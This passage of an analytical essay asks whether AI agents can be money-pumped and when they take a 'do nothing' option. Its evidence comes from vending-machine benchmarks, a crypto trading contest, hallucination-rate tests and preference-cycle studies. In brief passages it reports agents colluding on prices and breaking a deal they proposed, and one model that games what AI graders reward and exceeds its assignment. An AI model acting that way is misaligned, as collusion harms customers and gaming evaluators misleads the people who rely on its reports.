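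Two other models spent long periods doing nothing. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it found that its goods had been delivered, and it then made some sales. OpenAI's o3-mini failed to call a tool for about 1,300 messages. It repeatedly wrote that it was using the waiting tool, but only typed the tool's name.

Four of the models finished with less than $500 on average, but an agent that only waited would also have finished with less than $500, so these results don't by themselves show bad trading. The length of each model's runs is roughly the average number of days before sales stopped, divided by the share of the run that those days made up. That length gives a rough estimate of how much money an agent would have had left if it had only waited.

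| Model | Length of run | Net worth after only waiting | Actual net worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | $376 | $373 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 days | $320 | $338 |
| GPT-4o | 129 days | $242 | $335 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 158 days | $184 | $274 |

Haiku did about as well as an agent that never tried to sell anything. The other three did better, even though they lost money.

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, five times without the daily fee, so that waiting cost nothing. Sales did not rise. The model seemed to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day instead of working toward a sale. Five runs with one weak model are not much evidence, but they count against the idea that language models are always too quick to act.

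An agent that only waited would go bankrupt in the successor test. The test simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. The agent again starts with $500, pays $2 a day and fails after ten missed payments, according to a third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. If it only waited, its money would run out after 250 days, and it would fail about ten days later.

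In this version, the agent also pays for the tokens it uses to think. According to the summary, the charge is $100 per million output tokens, and a run typically uses 60 to 100 million. At 60 million, the agent would pay $6,000 over the year, about eight times the $730 it pays in daily fees. An agent that deliberates at length over whether to make a trade may therefore lose more than one that quickly decides to wait.

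Models have improved much since the first test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs, the company behind these tests, estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, but that figure is not for the competitive version.

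### A trading contest with a free option to hold

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the lab Nof1, six language models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. Each model received new market data every two or three minutes and had to make a decision each time, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* lists the options as buying, selling, holding or closing a position.

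A model that chooses "hold" makes no trade. If it has only cash, it keeps the cash, but if it has bet on the price of bitcoin, it keeps the bet, which may gain or lose value before the next decision. A model that never opened a position could therefore do nothing for the whole contest without losing money, unlike the vending agent.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that the first season ended on November 3, 2025. The table shows the results from Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* and adds an imaginary trader that held cash throughout.

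| Trader | Gain or loss |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Cash throughout | $0 |
| Claude | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Doing nothing would have taken third place. Between them, the six models lost $16,829, or 28% of their starting money.

Gemini and Claude must have chosen to hold, or had no reason to do anything else, at the great majority of their decisions, so their losses do not show that they ignored the option to hold. Gemini made 238 trades over the season and Claude made 38. A model that decides every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day, so even Gemini's trades for the whole season would account for only about half of one day's decisions.

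The models may still have traded too often. Nof1 said that trading costs dominated the results of early runs because the models kept taking small gains that the fees then erased. If opening and closing a position cost $10 in fees, Gemini's 238 trades would have cost $2,380, while 38 trades would have cost $380. The remaining $3,291 of Gemini's loss would presumably have come from betting on the wrong price movements.

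A model that trades cash for bitcoin and back again, paying fees on the way, has made a round trip like the professor's. But like Alice with her oranges, it may just have made a bad forecast. Its preferences would be the cause of the loss only if it expected to end up with less money and traded anyway.

Nof1 began another season later that month with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day with an average profit of more than $500, though one day's trading is weak evidence of skill.

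### Agents that deal on someone else's behalf

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending agents, points out that most commercial tests of AI agents end when a task, conversation or transaction is complete. Such tests can show a bad purchase but are usually too short to show a money pump. Tests in which an agent runs a shop are better suited to finding one, because the agent's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterward. *AutoVend* lists several such tests, set in online stores, a supermarket and vending machines.

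In the competitive vending test, the models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. So these agents could break a deal, including one they had proposed.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. The company reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of them had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered credits for its Happy Hour price, which amounted to borrowing from customers on terrible terms. Nothing forced the agent to make this offer, and it could have kept selling snacks at the normal price.

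An agent that acts for a user may also have to decide whether to accept an offer. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept payments of between €0.10 and €1,000 in return for inconvenience to the user, such as lost time. The models could refuse. Asking in a language other than English raised the payment they required, in some cases as much as a hundredfold. The only two exceptions were in Chinese.

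This resembles the case of the man who valued the same car radio differently depending on when he was asked to buy it. Suppose a model would give up an hour of the user's time for €2 in English but for no less than €200 in another language. Someone could buy the hour for less by writing in English. To run a money pump, they would also have to sell the hour back at a higher price, and the experiment measured what models accept for lost time, not what they would pay to recover it. Even without a money pump, the user can lose out through a single underpriced sale.

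### Questions a model could decline to answer

A model that does not know a fact can admit it. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the remaining questions.

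Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in October 2026 at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives higher rates for OpenAI's next models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. All six models had the same free null action, and the two Gemini models used it far more than the others.

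The test's main score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude scored 48 with a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 |

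Claude knew more than Carbon and scored lower. If it had declined every question that it got wrong, it would have scored about 65.

That is the most it could have gained, because a model can't tell exactly which of its answers are wrong. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it adds

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

to the expected score, so a model should answer whenever *p* is above one half. Suppose it is 60% sure of each of 100 answers, and is right to be. It should give all of them, and can expect 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate on those questions would then be 100%, although it made the best choice every time. So a high rate is a sign of reckless guessing only if many of the guesses were less likely than not to be right.

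Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. A developer who wants to raise that number has no reason to let a model decline to answer, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises accuracy slightly on average.

Developers can change how often their models decline. Models could already decline in the first version of the test, for which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Artificial Analysis has since removed some questions that had become too easy, but this is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

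Agents can also do more than their users want. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, complains in the review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward and often goes beyond its assignment. This judgment is based partly on other users' complaints. It is consistent with the model's high rate of guessing, but guessing at facts and taking on unrequested work could have different causes.

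### Whether the models have cycles to exploit

To find out whether language models have circular preferences, researchers usually ask them to choose between two options at a time.

Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) used choices across many scenarios to ask whether a model's preferences fit a single utility function, and found that they fit better as models became more capable. The analysis assumes that each option *i* has a fixed score θᵢ, and that the model picks *i* over *j* if

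θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ,

where the two ε terms are random noise. On this assumption, any cycle in the answers is an accident of the noise.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same general method on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The models also passed checks for transitivity.

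Accuracy of 94.4% still leaves room for cycles. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and each of its choices independently departs from that ranking with probability *e*. It produces a cycle if only the choice between A and C goes the wrong way, or if only the other two do. The chance is

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

If *e* is 5.6%, about 5.3% of triples form a cycle. An exploiter would have trouble using these cycles because the model might answer differently the next time. Its departures are also probably concentrated among options it values almost equally, where a small fee would make it refuse the exchange.

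Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between two investment portfolios. Each question gave the expected return and riskiness of both portfolios and allowed a one-token answer. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models' choices were transitive in all or nearly all cases. This eases Buchanan and Foster's worry about money pumps, at least for options described by two numbers.

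The models did worse when only the presentation changed. Changing a portfolio's position in the list could change how much a model favored it, and adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

Suppose a model values portfolios A and B equally but adds the equivalent of $5 to whichever is listed first. A seller who controls the order of the list might be able to exploit this bias even if the model's preferences contain no cycle.

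1. The model holds A. The seller lists B first, and the model switches to B.
2. The seller then lists A first, with a $1 fee. The model switches back.

The model now has A and is $1 poorer. Mandler's rule of keeping what one has would protect the model if it also required an alternative to be better by more than $5. Buchanan and Foster asked for separate choices and did not give the models a portfolio to hold, so their experiment does not show whether models would make these trades.

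The strongest evidence for cycles comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), which gave seven models with downloadable weights every pair from lists of 50 items. In two subjective tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people a runaway car should kill. In two factual tasks, they chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, and the models had to pick one item.

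If a single ranking plus noise explained the answers, a model that usually picks *i* over *j*, and *j* over *k*, should pick *i* over *k* at least as often as it does either of those. Writing *p*ᵢₖ for how often it picks *i* over *k*,

*p*ᵢₖ ≥ max(*p*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼₖ).

Chawla and colleagues found more violations than noise could explain for nearly every model and task, even after fixing the wording and the order of the options. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

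That example is a real cycle, but many violations are milder. A model that picks *i* over *j* 90% of the time, *j* over *k* 90% of the time, and *i* over *k* only 60% of the time violates the condition but still usually chooses in line with one ranking, so the measure is not a count of cycles. Violations on the factual tasks can't reflect circular values, because one city has more people than another. They must come from mistakes, and similar mistakes could explain some of the violations on the subjective tasks.

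Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and that an answer may come from any of them. The model would then resemble Bales's company board, whose majority votes form a cycle. Some models needed only one ranking for a given task, while others needed the equivalent of four or five.

Whether a money pump would work on such a model depends on when it changes rankings. Suppose it has three, and each is equally likely to produce an answer:

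- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

For each trade in the standard pump (A to C, C to B, and B to A−), two of the three rankings favor trading. The fee is too small to affect this. If the model picks a ranking afresh for every trade, it accepts all three with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it never completes the pump, because each ranking rejects one of the trades. Either behavior is compatible with the same overall pattern of answers.

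### What an "undecided" option would change

The experiments described earlier found that people tend to choose more consistently when they can put off choosing. Neither Buchanan and Foster nor Chawla and colleagues gave models this option. Buchanan and Foster score a model's completeness as the probability that it answers with one of the listed letters, so declining to choose lowers the score.

Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse anyway, especially in hard ethical cases, and may say that they are picking at random. Their statistical model treats this as a coin flip that happens with probability α. If a ranking would favor *i* with probability *q*, the model picks *i* with probability

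α/2 + (1 − α)*q*.

With α at 40% and *q* at 90%, the result is 74%. An observer who saw only the answers might think the model had a fairly weak preference, when it actually had a strong preference some of the time and none the rest of the time.

Random choices can also produce cycles. If a model has no preference among three options and must choose between each pair once, two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers are cycles, so it would appear to have circular preferences a quarter of the time. An "undecided" option would remove all of these cases, but not necessarily the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, since random choices average out to 50% for each option over many repetitions and do not break their condition.

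A direct test would give a model something to keep, offer it a series of trades, and include "no trade" among the answers in half of the runs. Comparing the two halves would show how much being able to decline protects the model.

### What happens to an agent that always declines

One way to compare these settings is to ask how an agent would do if it used the null action every time.

| Setting | Null action | Result of always using it |
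|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Wait for the next day | Loses $2 a day |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Wait for the next day | Goes bankrupt after about 260 days |
| Alpha Arena | Hold | Keeps $10,000 and comes third |
| AA-Omniscience | Decline to answer | Scores 0, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| One-token choices | None | Impossible |

Among these tests, the null action is missing only where researchers removed it to measure preferences. The tests are few and were chosen for what they measure, so they don't show what share of deployed agents lack a null action. But they do suggest that when an agent lacks one, it is usually because its designers chose to leave it out, and they could add it with a line of code. The daily fee is harder to remove, since running a real vending machine would also mean paying for its location.

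When agents can decline without penalty, models differ enough in whether they do so that training probably matters more than having the option. Suppose training gives a shopping agent 1 point for completing a purchase and nothing for failing or declining. An attempt with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0, so training favors the attempt. If each failure costs the user $5 in fees, the attempt is worth making only when a success is worth more than $45 to them, but the agent's score doesn't reflect this.
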